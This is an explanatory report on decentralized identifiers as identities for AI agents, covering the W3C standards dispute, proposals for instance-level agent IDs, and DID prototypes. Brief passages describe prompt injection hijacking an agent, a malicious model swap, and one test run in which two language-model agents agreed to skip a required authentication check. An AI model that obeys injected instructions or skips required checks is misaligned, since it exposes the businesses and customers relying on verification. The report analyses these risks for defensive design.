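# Decentralized identifiers as a possible standard for AI agent identity

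## What is a decentralized identifier, and what has been standardized?

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a web identifier whose holder can prove control of it with a cryptographic key, without an account at a central registry. It is a string of text that begins with "did:" and can name anything, including a person, a company, a shipping container or a piece of software. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, made DIDs an official standard in July 2022. Several groups now propose them as identities for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as purchases, with little supervision. Whether DIDs suit that job depends on what a DID can prove and how much of the technology W3C has standardized, both of which are easy to overestimate.

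### Rented identifiers

Most people do not own the identifiers they use. An email address works while the provider keeps the account open, and a customer who leaves loses the address. When W3C (2022) announced the DID standard, it compared this with the early days of mobile phones, when carriers owned the numbers and "rented" them to customers. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2026), the latest draft of the specification, adds that the issuer of an ordinary identifier decides what it refers to and when to revoke it, and that the identifier may stop working if the issuer goes out of business.

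Self-sovereign identity is the view that people should control their own identifiers and credentials instead of depending on a provider for them. Christopher Allen set out the idea in a 2016 essay and later co-wrote the DID specification (Blockchain Commons, *DIDs Ratified*, 2022). The specification (Sporny et al.) is less strict than the movement behind it because it lets implementers build DIDs on centralized systems, a choice that later drew criticism.

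### How a DID works

DIDs use public-key cryptography. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It can use the private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Generating a pair of keys takes a fraction of a second and needs nobody's permission, so an identifier built on one doesn't need an issuer.

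Take a fictional travel company that runs AI agents to book trips, and suppose it gives one of them this DID:

`did:web:travel.example:agents:42`

The identifier has three parts. The first, "did", marks it as a DID. The second, "web", names the DID method, a set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating one family of DIDs. The method's rules also determine what the rest of the identifier means. In did:web, the rest is a location on a website, here the domain travel.example followed by a folder for agent 42.

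A DID leads to a DID document, which holds public keys and contact addresses. A shortened one for agent 42 might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "did:web:travel.example:agents:42",
  "controller": "did:web:travel.example",
  "authentication": [{
    "id": "did:web:travel.example:agents:42#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:travel.example:agents:42",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..."
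  }],
  "service": [{
    "id": "did:web:travel.example:agents:42#help",
    "type": "CustomerSupport",
    "serviceEndpoint": "mailto:help@travel.example"
  }]
}
```

The "authentication" entry holds the public key for checking that a message comes from agent 42, and the "service" entry gives the address for complaints. A document can also list separate keys for other purposes, such as signing statements or setting up encryption. Sporny and colleagues require only one top-level property, "id", so a valid DID document may contain no keys at all, in which case nobody can use it to prove anything.

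Now suppose a hotel's booking system gets a message from a program that claims to be agent 42. The check runs like this:

1. The hotel's software hands the DID to a resolver, a program that takes in a DID and returns its DID document. The resolver reads "web", applies that method's rules, and fetches the file agents/42/did.json from travel.example.
2. The hotel generates a random number that it has never used before and sends it to the agent as a challenge.
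3. The agent signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
4. The hotel checks the signature against the public key in the document.

If the signature is valid, the other party currently has the private key. The number must be new each time because an eavesdropper could otherwise record a valid signature and replay it.

The hotel also trusts the lookup in step 1. *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026) distinguishes "verifiable" resolution, which guarantees the integrity of the result as far as the method allows, from "unverifiable" resolution, which guarantees nothing. A hotel takes less risk by running its own resolver than by querying a stranger's. Many users have relied on someone else's resolver. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, offered a free public one until October 2026, when it retired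 the service and directed visitors to services that its members run (*DIF Newsletter #66*, 2026).

Keys can leak or get lost, so the controller of a long-lived identifier needs a way to replace them. In key rotation, the controller puts a new public key in the DID document. The DID stays the same, so a hotel that has agent 42 on file doesn't need to update its records. Deactivation retires the DID. Sabadello and Zagidulin also define a way to request a DID document as it stood on a given date, which someone would need to check a two-year-old signature, but support for it is optional.

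### Who is named and who is in charge

The DID subject is the thing a DID names, and the DID controller is whoever may change the DID document. For agent 42, the subject is the agent and the controller is the travel company, so the "controller" line in the document contains the company's DID. The agent can hold the private key and use it to answer challenges, but it can't replace the key.

Sporny and colleagues illustrate the split with a parent who controls a child's DID document. The parent lets the child log in from the child's own phone, but the child may not be able to add a second phone without asking. They call someone in the child's position a DID delegate. Their definition of a controller also covers "autonomous software", so the specification allows a company to give an agent control of the agent's own document. The top-level "controller" line is optional, so the hotel may not find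 out whether the company or the agent controls the document.

### Why the method matters

The DID method almost entirely determines how much a holder must rely on outside parties. In did:key, the part after the second colon is an encoded public key, and a resolver derives the DID document from it without contacting anyone. Methods such as did:ion and did:sov use a distributed ledger, a record that many computers keep in agreement and that is very hard to alter.

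| Method | Who can change the keys | Who can take the identifier down | Outside system it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Nobody; a new key means a new DID | Nobody, not even the holder | None |
| did:web | Anyone who can edit the file on the website | The site's operator, its hosting company or its domain registrar | The domain name system and web hosting |
| Ledger-based (did:ion, did:sov) | Whoever holds the control keys, by recording a signed change | The controller, by recording a deactivation; the DID also stops working if the ledger does | The ledger and the computers that run it |

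Ryan Grant (2023), whose company opposed a plan for W3C's DID working group to standardize methods, sharply criticized the two simplest ones, did:key and did:web. Grant pointed out that did:key's own specification strongly discourages using it for interactions lasting weeks to months, because the owner of a stolen key cannot replace or cancel it. With did:web, the controller can quietly rewrite the file to offer different keys at different times, then disown an earlier signature. The method is also only as secure as the accounts at the companies that host the domain. Grant was arguing a case, but the facts hold up. Supporters of standard methods concede the point about did:key in W3C's *DRAFT DID Methods Working Group Charter*, which recommends methods of that type for short-lived DIDs.

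*The did:webvh DID Method*, by Curran, Jordan and colleagues, specifies a partial fix for did:web. The method keeps did:web's rule for turning a DID into a web address and adds a published log of every version of the DID document. The versions are chained together so that a reader can verify the history from creation to deactivation, which makes it much harder to change that history unnoticed. The log still sits on a website that somebody has to pay for, though.

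For the travel company, did:web is the obvious choice. It costs almost nothing, and the DID contains a domain that customers may recognize. But companies rent domain names too, paying registrars by the year. If the travel company lets travel.example lapse, all its agents lose their identifiers, and the next owner of the domain can publish new keys under the old DIDs.

### What a DID proves, and where credentials come in

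A successful challenge proves that the other party controls a private key matching the DID document. It does not prove the name of the company behind the DID, that the subject is an AI agent rather than a person, or that either is honest. A thief with a copy of the key would also pass. With did:web, the hotel also learns that somebody able to publish on travel.example put the key there. Sporny and colleagues intend each person or organization to have as many DIDs as it likes, so an unfamiliar DID may belong to someone already known under a different one, which matters a good deal for assigning blame.

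Facts about the subject have to come from elsewhere, usually from verifiable credentials. A verifiable credential is a statement about a subject that an issuer signs and a holder shows to a verifier. The Daily Swig's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* likens these credentials to digital birth certificates and driver's licenses. Suppose a licensing authority, the issuer, signs a statement that a licensed travel agency operates did:web:travel.example:agents:42. Agent 42, the holder, stores the statement and presents it to a hotel, the verifier. The hotel checks the signature with the authority's public key, then challenges the agent to prove that it controls the DID named in the credential. A stranger who has copied the credential would fail this challenge. The hotel can check the signature without contacting the authority, but it must know the authority's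 real key and decide whether to trust the authority's statements.

Stephen Wilson, who runs the consultancy Lockstep Group, told The Daily Swig that this is the deepest problem with DIDs. Businesses mostly care about facts such as whether a customer is old enough, licensed or insured, and outside authorities still certify those facts. Markus Sabadello, a co-editor of the specification, stressed in the same article that people share their data only when they explicitly allow it. That improves privacy but doesn't resolve Wilson's problem, because a DID removes the need for someone to issue the identifier but not the need for authorities to certify facts about its holder.

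### A standard without a method

*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2022) standardized the syntax of DIDs and a data model for DID documents, but it did not include any methods. Two products can therefore both conform to the standard and still be unable to look up each other's DIDs if they support different methods.

Google, Apple and Mozilla lodged formal objections over this in 2021. W3C's Director, who made its final decisions at the time, had to address such objections before a specification could become a Recommendation, W3C's name for a finished standard. *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec* (Reed and Sabadello), the notes of a workshop session, prints all three texts, one under the heading "Anonymous". The anonymous one must be Apple's, since the notes name all three objectors and attribute the other two texts to Google and Mozilla. This is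 consistent with Hyperledger's *2021-09-08-Aries Working Group Call* (2021), which lists Apple and Google as asking for changes and Mozilla as objecting on principle.

The main complaint was that DIDs did not work together. Google argued that nobody could judge the effect of DIDs on the web without reviewing the methods, none of which had got past "provisional" in the register. The first standard for web addresses had defined ten schemes along with the general syntax, and Google wanted DIDs held back until at least three methods were ready. Apple asked for at least one interoperable method that works out of the box. Mozilla saw more than 50 registered methods and no interoperability as a sign that inventors had more to gain from creating a method than from adopting an existing one. Even Microsoft, which supported publication, wanted a reference method that every implementer would have to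 support.

Manu Sporny (2021), an editor of the specification, replied that the working group had done what its charter asked. The charter called for a shared syntax and data model, and it excluded standardizing methods because some W3C members had opposed that when the group was set up. To test the syntax and data model, developers submitted implementations of 47 of the 112 registered methods to a suite covering 137 features, and the vast majority passed on every feature they used. Sporny also counted 346 registered URI schemes (the "http" and "mailto" at the front of web addresses), of which a handful see heavy use, and expected the market to favor a few DID methods in the same way.

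Google was not persuaded, and in March 2022 Chris Wilson replied for the company in an exchange that Philippe Le Hegaret (2022) of W3C's staff published as *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*. Wilson wrote that a fair comparison for the 112 DID methods was the 15 or so address schemes that people had defined or imagined when web addresses were first standardized, not the number nearly 30 years later. Le Hegaret accepted that correction. Wilson also argued that a programmer could not write interoperable software from the DID specification and the standards it cites. The methods that did interoperate always seemed to be did:key or did:web, which leave parts of the DID document unused.

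Both sides were right, but about different questions. The group met the test in its charter. But a shared document format doesn't help a hotel that cannot fetch the document, and Sporny's figures are not relevant to that problem.

The objection about centralization was weaker. Google and Mozilla pointed to did:ccp, a registered method that ran on a single server, and Mozilla said that admitting such methods contradicted the group's goals and the technology's name. Sporny answered that most methods were more decentralized than that, and that a group with the power to forbid people's choices would itself be a central authority. The group had drawn up a list of criteria for judging methods, and according to W3C's *DID Method Rubric v2.0* it deliberately avoided imposing one definition of "decentralized". Google later clarified that it did not insist on "truly decentralized" methods, but wanted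 the group to pick some good ones and standardize them.

The last dispute was about energy. Some ledgers, including Bitcoin's, rely on proof of work, in which computers compete at deliberately demanding calculations for the right to add records. Mozilla wanted W3C to block such technology from its specifications, even as an option. Sporny replied that the group was writing guidance on environmental impact and that the wider argument was far outside its remit. His reply barely addresses Mozilla's objection, but the problem is limited to methods that use such ledgers, and an identifier like agent 42's needs only a web server.

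The procedure also caused resentment. In an open letter, Sporny (2021) counted 40 member companies in favor of publication and 3 against, and complained that the working group first heard of the objections days before the poll closed. The complaint was only partly fair, because by Wilson's account Mozilla had already objected to the group's charter in 2019, though not formally.

On June 30, 2022, W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) announced that the Director had overruled all three objections. Ralph Swick signed the decision for the Director, Tim Berners-Lee. As The Daily Swig reported, the decision found enough proof that developers could implement the specification and treated later improvement as a normal part of developing internet standards. W3C said the working group would next deliver standard methods and show that their implementations worked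 together.

### The state of the specifications in late 2026

The working group did not go on to standardize methods. Grant and several others opposed the idea in 2023, arguing that a group in charge of the common specification should not also favor some competing methods over others. They wanted it to standardize resolution, the lookup step, and Grant cited conversations in which some of the original objectors had become more open to that. The group's mission in W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024) is to maintain the DID specification and seek consensus on resolution.

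On March 5, 2026, DID 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C asks developers to try out a specification. It changes little about how a DID works. According to PPC Land's *W3C pushes DIDs v1.1 to implementations*, much of the revision is reorganization, including moving the material on resolution to a separate document, DID Resolution. That document reached the same stage on August 6, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). The group published a further draft of it on November 28. DID 1.1 cannot leave the candidate stage until DID Resolution has met its own criteria for leaving it.

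Those criteria partly meet what Google asked for in 2021. According to Sabadello and Zagidulin, every feature needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other. Each implementation must support at least two openly specified methods that more than one implementation supports. If DID Resolution passes, software from different makers will demonstrably be able to look up identifiers that use at least two methods, but this will not make those methods W3C standards.

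Standardizing DID methods would fall to a separate DID Methods Working Group, which in April 2026 existed only as a draft charter. The draft calls for at least one standard method of each of three kinds: a short-lived one like did:key, one based on websites, and a "fully decentralized" one with no single point of failure. At a November 2025 meeting, a participant noticed that did:webvh was on both the web-based and the fully decentralized lists, and was told that the drafters had not known where to put it (W3C, 2025). In January 2026, Sporny (2026) wrote that the community had not yet agreed on which features belonged in which methods. A month later, Sporny (2026) reported that the charter was on hold until a W3C member volunteered as co-chair. By April the draft named two chairs but still listed the start date as "TBD".

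Outside W3C, the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) runs a project to recommend methods, and had set up a separate group so that non-members could submit theirs. *DIF Newsletter #67* (2026) announced in November that this group would merge back into an older one, where the project would continue, because every submission so far had come from a member. A recommendation from the foundation may help the travel company choose a method, but it does not have the status of a W3C standard. The draft W3C charter allows 18 months from the first meeting to a finished Recommendation, so a group that started in December 2026 would finish around the middle of 2028.

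## What would an identity for an AI agent have to establish?

A hotel that challenges agent 42 learns that the other party holds a particular key. It would probably also want to know who runs the agent, whether the agent has caused trouble elsewhere, and whom to call if it mistakenly books the same room many times. In three papers, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues worked out what an identity for an AI agent would have to contain. Because they started from accountability rather than a particular identity technology, their requirements are a useful test for DIDs.

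### Visibility

The first paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, deals with what outsiders can find out about agents already in use. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Tests before release can't supply this information because users later connect agents to new tools and give them instructions that no tester saw. An agent may also take many consequential steps before a human notices, and it may start sub-agents to do parts of its task.

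Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measures. Agent identifiers show others that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in stronger forms, which agent it is. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks bad behavior as it happens, without requiring anyone to keep records. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. Monitoring and logs partly depend on identifiers. For example, a log entry about a fraudulent booking is of limited use if nobody can tell which agent made the booking. The deployer, the organization that runs an AI system and serves it to users, would do most of the work because it can already see the system's inputs and outputs. In the running example, the deployer is the travel company.

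### Instances, not models

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach identifiers to instances. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own user and interaction history. A single chat session is roughly one instance. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add the agent's tools and memory to the definition and compare instances to the numbered processes an operating system uses to track running programs.

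Suppose the travel company serves 10,000 customers, each with a copy of the same model. One customer's copy reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection) and starts sending the hotel fake bookings. The hotel can't identify that copy by the model's name, because the other 9,999 copies share the name and behave well. The hotel needs to single out the one copy, find out what happened to it and stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for IDs fine-grained enough to separate otherwise identical agents. On this view, the DID ending in "42" should name one customer's agent, not the whole booking product.

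### What existing identifiers miss

Websites already have several ways to tell visitors apart. The 2024 and 2025 papers by Chan and colleagues explain why none of these reliably picks out an instance:

- **API tokens** are secret strings that a service gives to a customer's software in order to recognize its later requests. A token usually stands for a user or a device, and it means nothing to any other service. If the rogue agent moves on from the hotel to an airline, the airline sees a different token. Tokens also don't cover two agents that deal with each other directly, or show which agent started a sub-agent.
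- **User accounts** separate one customer's activity from another's, but not two agents that work for the same customer.
- **IP addresses**, the numbers that direct internet traffic, can change, and several users may share one.
- **Watermarks** are hidden marks in AI-generated content. They indicate that some AI made a text or picture, without information about the particular system, and a hotel booking contains no picture to mark.

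A request can also simply state the name of the AI system that sent it, but an attacker can copy the name.

The case against tokens is the weakest of these. A hotel could identify each instance by issuing a new token for every session, but the airline wouldn't recognize those tokens.

### What goes into an agent ID

The proposed solution, which the 2025 paper calls an agent ID, has two parts: a unique identifier for the instance, and attributes, meaning any information that might help someone dealing with it. The tail number on an aircraft works similarly, because it leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. For one customer's booking agent, an ID might look like this:

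```
identifier:   trip-booker-3:7f21c9
deployer:     the travel company
system card:  [link] tests and known limits of trip-booker-3
incidents:    [link] reports about trip-booker-3
ancestors:    none
descendants:  trip-booker-3:7f21d0
```

The first half of the identifier names the system, and the second half names the instance. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system and its test results. The last two lines link to the instances this one came from and to those it has created, in this example a sub-agent that compares hotel prices.

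Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with the system card, the incidents and the family links. Incident records for individual instances would become worthwhile once agents run for longer. The researchers would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for instance when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure. Different readers could see different parts of an ID, since an agent's instructions may contain both a customer's private details and evidence of tampering.

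### Copies, branches and mergers

Software can be copied, rewound and combined, so the boundaries of an instance are not always obvious. Chan and colleagues propose rules for the awkward cases:

| What happens | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user has the system regenerate an answer | A new instance; if both conversations continue, each gets an ID that links to the original | The two conversations no longer affect each other |
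| The user reloads a saved session | Keep the original ID (a tentative suggestion) | Earlier incidents and instructions still bear on its behavior |
| Someone fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further | A new system identifier that links to the old one | Further training can change how the system behaves |
| Software combines several instances into one | A new ID that links to the ID of each part | The parts can go on running separately |

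An ID should lead to anything in the past that could influence what the instance does next. Exactly where one instance ends and another begins therefore matters less than it seems. If the travel company gave a reloaded session a new ID, a hotel could still follow the link back to last week's complaint.

An agent's identity therefore depends heavily on the links between sessions, which users can break. Chan and colleagues note that a user could copy the inputs of an old session into a new one by hand, and the deployer's software would treat the two as unrelated. The deployer could search a customer's sessions for similarities, but Chan and colleagues would reserve this for high-stakes uses because it is intrusive. A user could also write a program that combines two instances without the deployer noticing.

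*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, contains a more basic objection. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run many instances at once, so nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. This is a serious problem for models that people run on their own computers, but less so for the travel company, which starts every copy itself and can count them.

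### Four conditions for trust

Suppose the hotel receives an ID along with a booking request. According to Chan and colleagues, it can rely on the ID only if all of the following hold:

1. The ID that arrived is the one that its author created.
2. The stated author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that sent the request.
4. The hotel trusts the author.

Each of the first three conditions has a matching attack. In tampering, someone alters the ID on its way to the hotel, perhaps to delete a link to past incidents. Ordinary encrypted web connections already prevent this. In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and passes it off as the travel company's. The company can defend against this by signing its IDs, as long as the hotel knows the company's real public key. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could vouch for the key.

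Instance spoofing is harder to stop. The attacker copies a genuine ID, including its signature, and attaches it to messages from a different agent. The signature is still valid because the ID is unchanged. The defense is to bind the ID cryptographically to each output of the instance, much as the C2PA standard binds a record of origin to a photograph. If this protection failed, an innocent customer might be blamed for a stranger's agent, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

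They leave aside the fourth condition and whether the attributes are accurate. Even an honest author can provide wrong or outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have passed every technical check and still given readers outdated information. These omissions are reasonable for a first proposal, but they leave out the part of the problem that cryptography can't solve.

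### Tracing a scam call

The most detailed use for IDs in the 2024 paper is a fraud investigation. A user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly through different deployers. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a telephone company, which saves it in the record of each call. The ID names the sub-agent's deployer and links to the original agent. When victims complain, the company alerts the police, who contact the deployers and may need a warrant to see their logs. The police then follow the links to the original agent and its user.

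Without IDs, the police could trace IP addresses through internet providers if the telephone company had recorded them. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in this case. They also point out that a scammer could pick deployers that don't issue IDs, or run the agents without one. They respond that the telephone company could refuse access to agents without an ID. That would help, but the trail also depends on the links between sub-agents and their parent, which a scammer would want to break.

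The other two scenarios are simpler. In one, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and spams discussion forums. Any forum can cancel the agent's token, but this doesn't keep the agent out of other forums. If the agent has an ID, its deployer receives several complaints about the same instance and can shut it down. In the other, a trusted third party checks an agent's history for prompt injections and adds a certificate to its ID. The third party would have to read the whole history, which may include private conversations.

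### Who would ask for IDs

An agent's user gains little from being traceable, so demand for IDs has to come from others. Chan and colleagues expect it from three sources. Governments could require banks to collect IDs from AI systems that make large transactions. Service providers could slow down agents that lack an ID, or build convenient connections only for agents with IDs. Other people's software could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, much as browsers warn about websites without a valid security certificate. Some governments may begin without a mandate. In China's national agent-identity layer, linking an agent to a person is voluntary under present law, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026).

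The argument about service providers has held up less well than the others. In 2024, agents struggled with web pages designed for people, so a special connection for agents was attractive and its owner could set conditions for using it. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser doesn't need such a connection, because it shops on Amazon through the customer's own logged-in account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, and that Amazon alleged it could not tell the assistant from a human. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court vacated it, holding that Amazon was unlikely to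 succeed under the federal anti-hacking law. The dispute shows a weakness in the case for demand, because a service may want an agent's ID in order to block the agent, which gives the agent's maker a good reason to withhold it.

At the end of 2025, most of the 30 prominent agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did not disclose by default that they were AI. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its web requests, so that a website can distinguish it from an impostor, and that the internet company Cloudflare has a scheme for checking such signatures. A signature that identifies the product still doesn't show which customer's session sent the request, so it falls short of an instance-level ID.

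Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, because IDs bring costs and privacy risks and their wider effects are uncertain. The trials should concentrate on agents that can do a lot of damage, such as those that move money or contact people. Agents without IDs should keep their access, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can make. This is hard to reconcile with the scam-call scenario, where the remedy was to refuse agents without IDs access altogether. A cap may be a workable compromise, since a scammer who can place five calls a day is much less dangerous than one who can place five thousand.

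### Agents without a deployer

The implementation in *IDs for AI Systems* relies on a deployer. A travel company, for example, can issue and sign an ID whenever a customer opens a new session, and it can respond to complaints. Someone who downloads a model and runs a booking agent on a laptop has no such company to do this.

For agents that users run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the services agents need, such as banks or booking sites, could make access conditional on an identifier, whoever runs the agent. But if services accepted only agents from approved deployers, that would pressure users to stop running their own. The paper therefore suggests open-source tools that let users add identifiers themselves, and independent bodies to certify them. Another option is to take compliance into account when deciding a user's legal liability, instead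 of blocking the agent.

The model for the certifying body is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free certificates that websites use to prove they are authentic. *IDs for AI Systems* also uses this model but leaves the practical details to future work. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain name, which a program can do in seconds, but it is unclear what a similar service would check about an agent on a laptop. Let's Encrypt is also a central issuer, and in the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues list as an open question how agent IDs could avoid the known problems of such certificate authorities.

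None of the three papers proposes DIDs, though they are an obvious candidate. *IDs for AI Systems* cites the DID standard once, among internet and security protocols that might provide inspiration. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions verifiable credentials only in a research question about certifying agents. A later paper, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), favors DIDs for agents in decentralized systems because they are globally unique without a central provider.

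An agent ID has to identify the agent uniquely and establish its attributes. Uniqueness is easier, since someone running an agent on a laptop could get a unique identifier from did:key. Attributes are harder because only the user is available to state them, and a hotel has no reason to trust a stranger's claim that an agent has a clean record.

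## How can an AI agent use a decentralized identifier, and what have prototypes shown?

A DID is most useful when agents from two companies that have never worked together need to deal with each other. The companies share no login system, so each agent needs proof of identity that the other can check by itself. Prototypes built since 2025 show that DIDs and credentials can supply this proof with modest overhead. It is much harder to show that the program using a key is still the agent that the other side expects.

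### Two agents meet

Suppose agent 42 wants to buy a ticket from an airline's sales agent, `did:web:airline.example:agents:sales`. The airline sells only to licensed travel agencies, and agent 42 should not give a customer's passport number to an impostor. The meeting could go like this:

1. The agents exchange DIDs, and each sends the other a new random number.
2. Agent 42 takes the credential that says it works for a licensed agency, adds the airline's random number, and signs the bundle with its own key. The standards call this bundle a verifiable presentation.
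3. The airline's software looks up agent 42's DID and checks the signature and the number.
4. The software looks up the DID of the credential's issuer and checks the issuer's signature. It also checks that the credential names agent 42's DID, that it hasn't expired, and that the issuer is on the airline's list of trusted issuers.
5. The agents swap roles. The sales agent presents a credential that says it may sell tickets for the airline, and agent 42's software runs the same checks.

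The expiry date matters because canceling a credential is difficult. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that without a central provider, an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits a single booking better than an agent that runs for months.

### Letting language models run the checks

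Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a system of this kind at the Technical University of Berlin. It had two security domains, each representing a separate organization and containing two agents, one of which issued credentials to the other. The agents' DIDs were on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. The design calls for organizations from different domains to govern the ledger together, but the experiment did not test this because neither domain helped run the ledger.

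A new agent starts with a basic credential, which identifies it as an agent and little else. The program that launched the agent signs this credential, and only agents in the same domain have the key to check it. The new agent shows the basic credential to the domain's issuing agent and gets a rich credential, which can include a role, an ability or a permission. Agents in other domains can check the rich credential, provided they trust its issuer. In the running example, the travel company's issuing agent might certify that agent 42 may buy airline tickets.

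The researchers also let the language models run the procedure. A prompt described the steps in plain language, and the model decided what to do next, called the tools and passed credentials along, while ordinary code did only the cryptography. The researchers chose this design because a model can judge claims written in free text, so organizations wouldn't have to agree on a fixed format first. The design also lets a model adapt the procedure, for example by checking only one side where that is appropriate.

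They tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The two domains used different toolkits for building agents, LangChain and AutoGen. Within each domain, each model did 100 runs in which two agents authenticated each other and one gave the other a rich credential. Each model also did 10 runs in which agents from the two domains authenticated each other over Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

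GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in the AutoGen domain and across domains, but its completion rate in the LangChain domain was low, even though the prompts were largely identical. Part of the reason was that the toolkits gave the models access to their tools in different ways. Several things went wrong:

- Models altered credentials while passing them along, by leaving out a required field or misspelling an attribute, which made the signature invalid.
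- Agents forgot data they had already received and asked for it again.
- Agents authenticated each other and then waited indefinitely instead of requesting the credential.
- Agents disagreed about which step they had reached and sent messages out of order.
- The checking software could not load a definition that a credential referred to, which was not the models' fault.

Most of these failures are inconvenient rather than dangerous, since an agent with a damaged credential is turned away. In one more serious run, an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough to issue a credential, although their instructions required checking both. If the unchecked agent was the one requesting the credential, an unknown program could have obtained a genuine credential that other agents would later accept.

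That happened once in more than 800 runs, with no attacker trying to persuade the agents to do it. An airline that handles thousands of bookings a day could not accept that rate.

Looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time. Almost all the rest was spent waiting for the models, which had to read every credential several times. The delay therefore came from using models to control the process rather than from DIDs.

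GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and current models would probably make far fewer copying mistakes. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also caution that the results depend heavily on their particular implementation. They plan to move the routing of credentials into ordinary code and leave the model to start conversations, decide what to share and interpret claims. This design is better even if models copy perfectly, because code can enforce a check that a model could be persuaded to skip.

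### Whose key is it?

Even a flawless check proves only control of a key, so there are at least three ways in which the airline could still be dealing with the wrong agent:

- **A stolen key.** The Berlin prototype kept its keys in ordinary files, which is fine for an experiment. Saucier, in *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls a private key in an environment variable (a common place for programs to keep settings) "a failed architecture". It recommends keeping keys in protected hardware or splitting control of them.
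- **A swapped model.** *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes an operator who registers a valid DID, builds up a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one.
- **A hijacked agent.** Instructions hidden in a web page make the right program sign the wrong booking with the right key.

The signature is valid in all three cases. Putting a hash of the model (a short fingerprint that changes if the model does) in the DID document does not solve the second problem, because nobody compares the hash with the model actually running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes combining the hash with a record of how the agent normally performs, so that a sudden change would reveal a swap. This might catch a crude replacement, but a malicious model that behaves normally until it handles a valuable booking would be much harder to spot.

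### Testing the agent: AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of the agent itself to the usual checks. The owner registers the agent's DID on the Ethereum blockchain with two pairs of keys. The agent signs messages with an operational key, while only the administrative key can change the DID document. Someone who steals the operational key can impersonate the agent until the owner replaces the key, but can't take over the DID.

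An issuer tests the agent before giving it a credential. To find out which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the reply. It also tests the agent's tools, runs benchmarks, and records the benchmark scores in the credential.

When two agents meet, they first go through the challenge and credential steps described above, then two further checks. One is a readiness probe, in which the airline's agent might send agent 42 a paragraph and ask for a one-sentence summary, today's date and a hash of the paragraph. A correct and prompt answer shows that agent 42 is online, follows instructions and can use its tools. Ordinary code checks the hash, and a second language model judges whether the written answer agrees with what the tools returned.

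In the context check, each agent computes a hash of the conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one agent has lost or changed part of the conversation, perhaps after a restart.

Registering a DID on an Ethereum test network took 15.37 seconds on average across 100 registrations. On the main network it would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. A full check took about 13.5 seconds: roughly 6.5 for the DID and credentials, about the same for the readiness probe, and less than one for the context check. The time barely changed as the number of pairs checking each other at once rose from 1 to 50.

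Waiting for the blockchain accounted for most of the 6.5 seconds. This is consistent with the Berlin result, where lookups were a tiny share of the total time because the model calls were slow. AgentDID handles credentials with ordinary code, so the blockchain wait is more noticeable. A thirteen-second wait is tolerable before buying a ticket, but not before each of a hundred price requests.

Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of faking an agent's identity or state. The proof assumes that the owner sets up the identity correctly, that the issuer does its job, and that the watermark and the other cryptography are secure. It also defines readiness only by behavior that the other side can observe, which narrows the result. A hijacked agent can still summarize a paragraph and compute a hash, so it could pass the probe. A new model could also pass if the travel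 company swapped it in after the issuer's watermark test. The context check covers the conversation between the two agents, so it would miss instructions that agent 42 picked up from another website.

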